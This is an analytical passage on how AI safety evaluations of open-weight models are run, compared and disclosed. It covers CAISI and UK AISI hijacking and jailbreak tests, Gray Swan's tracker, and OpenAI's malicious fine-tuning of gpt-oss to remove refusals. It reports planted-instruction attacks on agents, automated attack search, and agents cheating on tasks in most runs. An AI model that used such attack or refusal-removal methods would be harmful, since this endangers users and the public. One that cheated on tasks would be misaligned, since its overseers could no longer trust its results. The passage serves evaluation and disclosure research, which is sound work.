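The largest gap in the table between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is 36 points, on PortBench, a private test whose questions Z.ai could not have trained on. But the gap is almost as large on the public hacking puzzles, at 31 points, so the difficulty of the tests explains the gaps at least as well as secrecy does. When every model gets more than 90% of the questions right, their scores must be within 10 points of each other.

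Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disputes this because GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### Why one evaluator saw refusals and the other did not

CAISI tested refusals of hacking requests in two ways. It wrote 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It also gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, in which an AI agent has up to 300 turns to build a working attack on a known flaw, and GLM-5.2 refused none. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of ten about 6% of the time. The contrast with the 30 requests is still clear, and the model's refusals apparently depend more on a stated bad purpose than on the work itself.

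That could explain SaferAI's hacking result, if its tasks also left out any malicious purpose. The biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones, so it must have refused some. SaferAI reported no refusals on "dual-use" biology (work with both legitimate and harmful applications), possibly because its questions were milder.

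To confirm this, a reader would need SaferAI's tasks, its definition of a refusal, and the version of the model it ran, as well as the headline findings. CAISI keeps its biology questions private and does not publish how many there were, so even with SaferAI's complete records, the reader would be missing CAISI's half of the comparison.

Evaluators can also disagree because they compare the same model with different ones. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 might resist attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which scores models for the European Union's code of practice on AI, scored both GLM-5.2 and Z.ai's earlier GLM-5. Higher scores appear to mean safer models. GLM-5.2 averaged 79.7 and fell to 58.0 in the worst case, while GLM-5 averaged 82.9 and fell to 61.4. GLM-5.2 could easily be safer than its competitors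 and slightly less safe than GLM-5.

### Public attacks and attacks made for the model

An AI agent that reads a user's email may find instructions that an attacker planted there. If it follows them, the attacker has hijacked it. CAISI tests for this with HijackEval, a private benchmark set in a simulated office. Four attacker goals and three places to plant the instructions (an email, a calendar entry or a document) make 12 combinations.

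For each model and combination, CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on one set of scenarios, picked the most successful one, and measured its success on another set so that chance successes on the first would not inflate the result. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system that writes new attacks for a particular model, tests them and searches for better ones. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. Its perfect score against public attacks, which developers can train against, is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do. But the automated search covered only one of the 12 combinations, with five runs, so the model's resistance in the other 11 is uncertain.

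Results with jailbreaks were similar. CAISI tested 30 public jailbreaks and reported results for the most effective one on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the malicious hacking requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI measured detail by counting expected keywords, which does not show whether the instructions would work. CAISI does not mention using a separate set of requests to choose each jailbreak, so the success rates may be slightly too high for every model.

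All of these attacks used prompts alone, and CAISI did not test a copy with the refusals removed, so its results are a lower bound on the risk. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 without extra filters but left the filters on for the American models. Its comparison therefore mixes differences in refusal training with differences in filtering, as does Anthropic's comparison with GLM-5.3.

### Where DeepSeek's "eight months" comes from

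In an earlier evaluation, CAISI (2026) estimated that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the choice of tests. CAISI derived the eight-month figure rather than measuring it directly.

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

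$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

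CAISI converted points into months by finding an American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. CAISI's trend lines for the best American and Chinese models were also roughly eight months apart.

CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points for DeepSeek's score but none for its eight-month estimate. If the best American score rose by 460 points in eight months, it rose by about 58 points a month. By this rough calculation, the 28-point margin adds about half a month of uncertainty to the estimate. The choice of benchmarks matters far more, as DeepSeek's two-month figure shows.

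CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five subject areas and gave each area equal weight. Two of the nine are not public. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set was the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counted for a fifth of the total. PortBench was one of two software tests and counted for a tenth. About 30% of the weight on these nine benchmarks therefore came from tests that outsiders cannot run. With the public hacking puzzles, which made up the whole cyber area, the share rises to half. Those are the three tests that CAISI singles out as showing DeepSeek behind:

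| Test | Share of the weight | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 20% | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive | 20% | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | 10% | 44% | 78% |
| Six other tests | 50% | 74–97% | 79–100% |

Equal weighting is reasonable, but someone who mainly wanted help with mathematics would see almost no lag. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not pick them for their results, though an outsider would need a dated plan to verify that. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to put in its own report, so CAISI's selection is probably fairer.

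An outsider can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and rerun the seven public tests, but can't recompute CAISI's figure of 800. The calculation requires every model's result on every task, and CAISI published only averages. The averages understate the gap between the two models because they include easy tasks that both solve and hard ones that neither does. On PortBench, scores of 78% and 44% imply a 4.5-fold difference in the odds of solving a task, rather than a 14-fold one. DeepSeek's 32% on the hacking puzzles is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the puzzles and used the same statistical model to fill in the rest.

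CAISI's estimate of eight months seems plausible but high compared with others. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks mentioned earlier, open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's figure is at the bottom of the private range, even though most of its tests are public. A more basic objection is that the estimate relies on a single ability score, which averages over very different gaps. The model nearly matches its rivals in mathematics but trails them badly on puzzles.

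The set of tests also changed between assessments, so it is risky to read the results as a trend. The 15 benchmarks behind CAISI's overall score for GLM-5.2 include none for abstract reasoning. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which is four months newer than the model it matched with DeepSeek, although GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek scored within about two points of each other on most shared tests. GLM-5.2 did better on the hacking puzzles (39% against 32%) and slightly worse on PortBench. Some of its apparent progress over DeepSeek may come from leaving out an abstract reasoning test on which DeepSeek had done badly.

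### Kimi K3 and a network that outsiders can't attack

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot AI's planned deadline for releasing the weights, so nobody could yet check the results on a downloaded copy. The agencies ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. Z.ai also held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks in August while it strengthened the safeguards. During that time only selected security partners could use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

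One of the tests was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An agent starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average step reached | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

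Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts shows that it can complete the attack, but not how often. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from less than 1% to about 45%. The average step it reached is also hard to interpret because, as TechInformed notes, later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge. Kimi K3 reached the halfway point on average, but it had probably done much less than half of the work.

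The network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a built-in route for the attacker. The agencies conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

Moonshot has since released the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3, but repeating this test would also require the same network. UK AISI and CAISI describe the network's machines and rules in general terms, which is enough for another group to build a similar one. If Kimi K3 also got halfway through the new network, the result would support the agencies' conclusion but would not confirm the figure of 17, because networks differ in difficulty.

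ExploitBench, the agencies' other main test, is public. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it and never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models achieved this on about 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from this benchmark alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores.

Even this public test produced two scores for GLM-5.2. The joint assessment gives 24%, while CAISI's report from earlier that month gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If both figures are about equally precise, the difference is roughly twice what chance would typically produce. Neither document explains it. The agencies may have added runs or changed a setting, but a reader would need the logs to find out. The difference doesn't affect the ranking of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but it is a reason not to read much into gaps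 of two or three points.

### The December 2026 tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and sells security software for them, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website of safety results. It has reports on 78 models and uses 17 benchmarks, though not every model has been tested on every benchmark. Some benchmarks measure whether jailbreaks can extract help with chemical or biological weapons, and others measure how agents behave.

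Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models fared worst. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives supporting results for attacks that use planted instructions. These attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 2.3% against the closed Gemini 4 Argon.

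Two closed models did badly on another test, which measures how often agents cheat on tasks. Faisal (2026) describes the test in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. The closed models Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 cheated in 62.8% and 50.9% of runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%. Whether a model's weights are public does not determine whether it cheats.

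The tracker also lists two very different attack success rates for Nemotron, 94.3% in a test of planted instructions and 11.4% in a public contest that Gray Swan held in November. The two tests measure different kinds of attack, and the contest counted every message that participants sent, including failed attempts. Nemotron was still the easiest model to break in the contest, so the ranking is more informative than either percentage.

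Gray Swan publishes a description of its methods, a list of changes, a way to report errors and a policy on its independence. Anyone may reuse the data behind its charts. It keeps the test questions private, so outsiders can check a chart against its data but can't rerun the benchmark on a model they have downloaded.

Readers therefore have to trust the company more than they would with a fully public test. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that the company's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The company sells software that blocks harmful prompts and answers, so it could benefit when models look vulnerable. The published results do not obviously favour its partners. Nvidia helped introduce 12 of the 17 tests, but its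 own model came last on planted instructions.

The evaluators are also not entirely separate from one another. CAISI, UK AISI, Gray Swan and several AI developers worked together on a study of hijacking attacks that used data from a large public contest. If two of these organisations later rank models in the same order, their agreement may partly reflect shared attacks and methods. A group that had developed its own attacks would provide a stronger check on the ranking.

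## Deciding how much of an attack protocol to publish

CAISI and Gray Swan both keep some test questions private, so readers cannot verify all of their results. But publishing the complete record of a successful attack gives attackers a working prompt and the model's harmful answer, which they can use as easily as reviewers can.

People who find a weakness in ordinary software usually tell the maker first and publish after the fix. Some jailbreak researchers do the same with closed models. OpenAI received full details of the attack in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) before publication. Reporting can be frustrating. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two reports to Anthropic that brought no meaningful feedback, while OpenAI passed a similar report to the teams responsible.

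Waiting to publish an attack on an open-weight model doesn't lead to a complete fix, because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded. Maple and colleagues treated every decision about what to publish from the MLCommons benchmark as irreversible, and they judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically do rather than the typical harm.

### What a reviewer can do with each part

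A tester can decide separately about each part of a protocol and its records.

| Part | What a reviewer can check with it | How it could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and settings | Whether the test fits the claim, and which other results are comparable | Usually very little |
| Attack code | Whether the attack matches its description and works on other models | People who couldn't write the attack can run it |
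| Test questions | Whether the requests are really harmful and cover the stated subjects | Little, though a precise question about weapons may give away a useful detail |
| Outcome for each question | The arithmetic, the margin of error, and whether two attacks succeed on the same requests | Shows which subjects a model guards badly |
| Redacted transcripts | Whether the model refused, complied or changed the subject | May still contain a working prompt |
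| Full transcripts | Whether the judge scored the answers correctly | Contain working prompts and harmful instructions |
| Altered model | How the model behaves under any further test | Provides a model with its safeguards already removed |

Publishing the outcome of each request is often the best tradeoff between usefulness and risk. With the outcomes, a reader could recompute the 31% success rate for Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, and see which requests succeeded. The reader would still need the transcripts to check the judge's decisions.

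Withholding one part may achieve little if the others are public. Suppose Heron's tester publishes her code, settings and questions but withholds the transcripts. Anyone who can run Heron can repeat the attack and produce similar transcripts. Withholding them still keeps the harmful text from people who won't make that effort, but to stop those who will, she would also have to withhold the working prompts or the code.

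### What researchers have chosen to release

In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) published his code and the outcome of each of 1,000 tests (100 harmful requests to each of ten models), but he keeps the full conversations encrypted. Credentialed researchers who accept his terms can get redacted logs, in which category labels replace the harmful text. They can reproduce his analysis and rerun the attack, but they can't check the original judge's decisions against the original answers. The policy is slightly unclear because he also lists the "full conversation history" among the contents of the public records.

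Other researchers share sensitive material only under an agreement. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write attacks and another to resist them. They released the resisting model, the training code and an archive of attacks without the operational details, but withheld the attacking model altogether. Researchers must sign an agreement not to misuse the complete archive before they can see it. Reviewers can try new attacks on the resisting model, but can't directly test how strong the attacking model was.

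*Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) withholds the code for its attack on models that search for computer programs, but researchers who want to reproduce the attack can contact the first author. The paper still gives the formulas, so a capable programmer could probably rebuild it. Withholding code mostly stops less skilled people. Tools such as Jailbreak Foundry are weakening that protection, though not yet for attacks like this one that use a model's gradients.

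Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact prompts that worked and the descriptions of two test objectives. Verified AI safety researchers can request summaries of those objectives.

Under most of these policies, individual authors decide who counts as "verified" or "credentialed". This arrangement is fragile because an author may change jobs or stop answering email. An institution can keep records for longer and apply the same rules to everyone. MLCommons stores its prompts, answers, human labels and scores for authorised auditors and researchers. However, the one review of its attack code that Maple and colleagues mention came from a member organisation, which is weaker evidence than a review by someone unconnected to the benchmark.

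MLCommons also limits the detail in its results. It publishes an overall grade for each of the eight models, but gives results for each type of harm only as an average across all eight. As a result, neither an attacker nor a company choosing a model can look up which one is most helpful with weapons.

Accuracy is part of the reason. Each type of harm had only 24 original requests, and the judge made too many mistakes for the team to calculate a proper margin of error. MLCommons plans to publish more detail once it can calculate one, but Maple and colleagues expect never to publish separate results for each model on weapons that could kill large numbers of people. They do expect to publish each model's results on child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts said these would help organisations that respond to it.

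### STREAM and tests that stay private

Secrecy is easiest to justify for tests about chemical and biological weapons, but even there a developer can publish much more than a score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard for these tests with advice from 23 experts in government, research, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

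- the threat that the test is relevant to
- how the testers built and graded it
- how they drew out the model's abilities
- the results
- the human or other scores used for comparison
- how the developer interpreted the results

A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise.

Many of STREAM's criteria call for facts that wouldn't help an attacker, such as the number of questions, the exact model version and which safeguards were on. For sensitive material, the developer can print one example question and answer with the dangerous parts blacked out. The sample from McCaslin and colleagues hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows that the test requires a detailed protocol, not a single fact. The developer can also show the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's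 statement in the report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports that predate it, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports gave an example question. Anthropic's covered a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

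Reed and colleagues also show how much a harmless detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version that asked for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement, but readers could suspect this only if they knew which format OpenAI had used and how it differed from the harder one.

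STREAM grades the report, not the test, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test thoroughly. The first version covers sets of questions and answers, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, identifies a larger gap, the lack of an agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work.

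The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, sorts information by audience. Its March 2025 *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposed publishing general methods and main findings, sharing detailed methods within trusted networks, and telling only those responsible for a model's safety about its specific weaknesses. Wider sharing could follow once the developer had fixed the weakness, or after a set time such as 12 months.

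For open weights, only the time limit makes much sense, and old copies will be just as vulnerable when it expires. The Forum's advice on naming models is also hard to apply, because an open-weight model could easily meet the conditions both for and against being named. The Forum favours naming a model that is already publicly available, so that outside experts can help, but opposes naming one whose weakness could greatly increase biological risks.

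### When developers train on the test

Developers can train on any test they can download. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) points out that competition over scores gives them a reason to do so, and cites studies in which training on reworded or translated questions also raised scores. Developers may also train on a test indirectly, as the tracing of Olmo 3's training data showed.

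Safety classifiers provide some of the clearest warning signs. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one detector of malicious prompts got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data, and interprets the result as memorisation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared results on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate classifier on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. That drop is too large to be chance, but familiarity with the public prompts may not explain all of it. The new prompts were probably harder for any classifier because they hid the harm in a professional context, while the public ones were openly harmful.

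A tester can separate familiarity from difficulty by including an older model, released before the public questions came out. If $P$ is the attack success rate on public requests and $F$ is the rate on fresh ones, the effect of familiarity is roughly

$$(F_{\text{new}}-P_{\text{new}})-(F_{\text{old}}-P_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose an attack on a new model succeeds on 12% of public requests and 30% of fresh ones, while on the old model it succeeds on 40% and 42%. The fresh requests seem to be about two points harder to refuse, which leaves 16 points of the new model's 18-point gap to be explained by its familiarity with the public requests. With 200 requests in each set, the margin of error on that estimate is about 12 points either way, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. This check is much easier with open weights because the old model is still available.

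Training a model to resist a published jailbreak makes users safer from that jailbreak, so it isn't necessarily cheating. But the model's score on that jailbreak isn't evidence of how well it resists other attacks.

The model may also have learned to recognise the style of an attack instead of the harm in the request. In the MLCommons tests, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues list such recognition as one possible reason, along with judge errors and models that failed to understand the altered prompts. Testers could check by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreaks and seeing whether the models refused those too.

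### Secret, renewed and public tests

Keeping test questions secret is the most direct protection against this kind of training. This is easier with open-weight models, because the tester can run the model on her own machines. With a closed model, she normally has to send every question to the developer's servers.

Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from reviewing it. Chouldechova and colleagues spotted the badly chosen political requests in an earlier collection only because they could read them. A similar mistake in a secret collection might go uncorrected for years.

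Testers can partly answer this objection by publishing the judge's error rates and a sample of the questions, and letting outside reviewers inspect the rest. They can also publish a checksum of the questions before testing, which would later prove that they hadn't swapped any, but not that the questions were good.

Testers can also replace their questions regularly. Maple and colleagues cite JBDistill, which generates new prompts to replace familiar ones, and SORRY-Bench, which restricts access to its questions and releases them in numbered versions. *Gate AI* (2026) suggests testing on kinds of attack invented after a model's training data ends. Testers who replace their questions can publish the old ones, so reviewers eventually see them. Scores from different rounds won't be directly comparable, but testers can run old open-weight models on the new questions to measure the change in difficulty.

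Public attacks are still useful as a minimum check. If a well-known attack works on a model, that is strong evidence of weakness, and anyone can confirm it. Passing the check is much weaker evidence of robustness, as CAISI's hijacking tests of GLM-5.2 showed.

For most purposes, the best compromise is probably to publish some of the prompts and keep the rest private. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark that the jailbreak test builds on, has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, divided into a public practice set and a private official set. Reviewers can check the practice set for bad prompts, and the official score comes from prompts that developers haven't seen. If the two sets are equally hard, a much better result on the practice set suggests that the developer trained on it.

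### Do published attacks help defenders more?

Some researchers publish attacks on open-weight models in full. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) defends this on the grounds that skilled attackers already have plenty of documented methods, and that defences for open weights have to be inside the model and need much harder testing than they have had. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the organisers of JailbreakBench made a similar case for releasing their collection of working jailbreaks. They argued that most of the attack code was already public and that developers could use the prompts for safety training. Before the release, the organisers shared the collection with leading AI companies.

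*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) adds that motivated attackers would probably discover its retraining attacks anyway, and that waiting until more capable models were exposed to them could do much more harm.

These arguments have gaps. Older attacks are already public, which is a good reason to republish them, but not necessarily to publish a better one. Rediscovery by a few experts is less dangerous than a program that thousands of people can run. Maple and colleagues suggest asking whether a release merely documents a weakness or greatly reduces the effort, skill or resources needed to exploit it. Attackers can immediately use a published attack on copies of a model that nobody can repair, while defenders may have to wait for the next model. An attack developed on an open model may also work on closed ones.

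On the other hand, open-weight safeguards are already so weak that one more jailbreak may change little. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes. It also counts widespread red-teaming among the benefits of open models. The re-test of TAR, for example, relied on the published model and code.

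Nobody seems to have counted how often attackers use methods from research papers. The best evidence of misuse concerns a finished tool, used to make many of the models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed. This suggests that publishing easy-to-use programs and altered models calls for more care than publishing descriptions of methods.

The case for publishing an attack method seems stronger for ordinary jailbreaks of open-weight models, because the extra danger is small and other researchers need the details to test defences. It is weaker for an attack that restores dangerous biological knowledge when every known method has failed. Publishing such an attack could give attackers something they didn't already have, and the developer couldn't recall the released weights.

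## What developers test before release and what outsiders cannot repeat

A developer can attack its own open-weight model while it can still decide not to release it. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It tried to make the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could, using training methods, data and specialists that few outside reviewers have. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this "malicious fine-tuning".

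### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In their study for OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, the means to collect specialised data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on gpt-oss itself. Most public tampering tests assume an attacker with much less money.

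The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired answers so that it gives them more often. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and with slightly adjusted settings it kept its scores on general tests such as the GPQA science questions. They then tried to make it better at biology and, in a separate run, at hacking.

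For biology, they trained the model to search the web as it reasoned, using a mixture of public question sets and OpenAI's internal data. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into existing protocols for gpt-oss to find. Some of the training material was close to the test questions. This would be a fault in an ordinary benchmark, as it was with Olmo 3's practice prompts, but in a worst-case study it is safer to overestimate the model's ability than to underestimate it.

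The comparison models were a version of o3 without refusals and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
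| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Diagnosing errors in protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better, even before retraining |

The retrained model beat the human experts' score on the long answers but fell short of it on finding errors in protocols.

OpenAI's safety policy defines "High" as the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below it. Since the retrained gpt-oss mostly scored lower than o3, Wallace and colleagues concluded that it was below High too. But SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and on those the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average. The claim that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 in biology therefore depends on OpenAI's own tests. If the two are equal, gpt-oss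 would still be below High, but by no more than o3.

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models in the comparison. Those models would probably have scored higher with the same retraining, so the study likely overstated how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers already have.

Retraining made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The researchers trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on a separate set of professional-level puzzles, but the improvement was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. The researchers also gave the model a web browser, with sites containing solutions blocked, but in 74% of attempts it didn't try to browse. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising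 approach.

They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker looking for flaws in public code could make that many attempts unnoticed, but one attacking a live system probably could not. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then. In the gpt-oss study, every model failed every task in the simulated networks unless it got hints. Kimi K3 has since completed an attack on a simulated company network, although that network was not one of those used in the gpt-oss study.

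### What the public can repeat

OpenAI published only an outline of the method and did not release the retrained models, because the full details or the models could help an attacker. Outsiders can still repeat parts of the study.

| Part of the study | What an outsider can use |
|---|---|
| The model | The released weights, though OpenAI tested a slightly earlier version |
| Removing refusals | Public methods, which produce a similar result |
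| Training for biology | The public question sets, but not OpenAI's internal data or training software |
| Training for hacking | Puzzles from public competitions |
| Comparison with open-weight models | The same three models |
| Comparison with o3 | Only the public service, with refusals on |

An outsider who retrains gpt-oss and gets a lower biology score than OpenAI did learns very little, because the difference may come from having less data or skill. But Wallace and colleagues were trying to find the highest score that retraining could reach, so a clearly higher score on the same test and within the same budget would show that their estimate was too low, even if the outsider didn't know how OpenAI trained its version.

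The researchers list several reasons why the ceiling could be too low. Their training dataset was fairly small, and their agents used simple tools. They also left out a more expensive attack, which would train the model on the documents about dangerous subjects that OpenAI had filtered from its original training data.

### METR's confidential review

METR (2025), the non-profit behind the time-horizon estimates, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. OpenAI gave its reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. It asked them for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That limit would rule out most laboratory trials, in which people try to do practical work with a model's help. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights.

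METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had beaten the human experts on OpenAI's other three biology tests at the time. OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so it fixed the test and reran all the models. After METR suggested training material more like the test, OpenAI also added the protocols with planted errors to the training data.

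OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table shows eight adopted and one partly adopted, which may explain the difference. OpenAI adopted five of the seven suggestions for drawing out the model's abilities but only two of the six for additional tests.

OpenAI partly adopted one recommendation, which concerned the threshold for High. METR had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

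The missing criteria matter because the same scores can support opposite verdicts. o3 was below the High threshold if a model must beat the experts on all four tests, but had already crossed it if three are enough. The real rule is probably more complex, since OpenAI says it makes a holistic judgement, but readers can't check whether it applied the same standard to gpt-oss as to earlier models.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed one passage about the threshold at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the published paper with the earlier draft, and OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

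Qi and colleagues had much more freedom when they re-tested TAR, and anyone can repeat their work, but the defended models were already public by then. METR's advice came early enough to change OpenAI's experiment, which is especially valuable for a model that nobody can withdraw after release. But readers have to rely on METR's account, and METR relied on OpenAI's account of the final experiments.

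### How few open-weight developers do this

OpenAI's study is unusual. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a 2026 paper for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed four evaluation practices for risks that tests designed for closed models miss. They then reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the standard for all four practices, and most met it for none.

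Casper and colleagues noticed a similar gap in tampering tests. As far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it adversarially before release. Casper also worked on the RAND paper, so the two findings are not fully independent. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but unreported tests would be little help to someone deciding whether to trust a model.

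At least one major open-weight developer now endorses this kind of testing. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, worked with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), which calls worst-case tests with adversarial retraining a necessary step before releasing weights. The guidance also calls for auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states, and for developers to repeat the affected tests whenever they significantly change the training data, the model's structure, its tools or how they release it.

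They divide attackers into four groups, from ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. These groups can help one another. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the modified model, so that an ordinary user only has to download it.

OpenAI imagines an attacker that can't build a comparable model from scratch, which excludes the most powerful group. That exclusion is reasonable if the question is how much harm the release adds, since an organisation that could build its own gpt-oss has less need of OpenAI's. A harder case, which METR mentions as outside the study's scope, is a biology company that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the new weights. Everyone else would then benefit from the company's data.

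The framework is less helpful on when a developer should refuse to release a model. Tse and colleagues say the threshold should be lower for open weights than for closed ones, and that developers should weigh the model's abilities, its likely users and the setting against society's capacity to absorb the harm. They give no numbers for this adjustment, so two developers could follow the advice honestly and reach opposite decisions about the same model. An outsider would find it hard to say either was wrong.

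### What closed-model developers have

Many of the resources behind the gpt-oss study came from OpenAI's work on closed models. One was a version of o3 without refusals, which let the researchers measure what the model could do without first jailbreaking it. A tester without such a version, like SaferAI with Claude Opus 4.7, may be unable to tell whether a low score comes from inability or refusal. With open weights, an outsider can retrain the model to remove refusals, but careless retraining may also damage its abilities.

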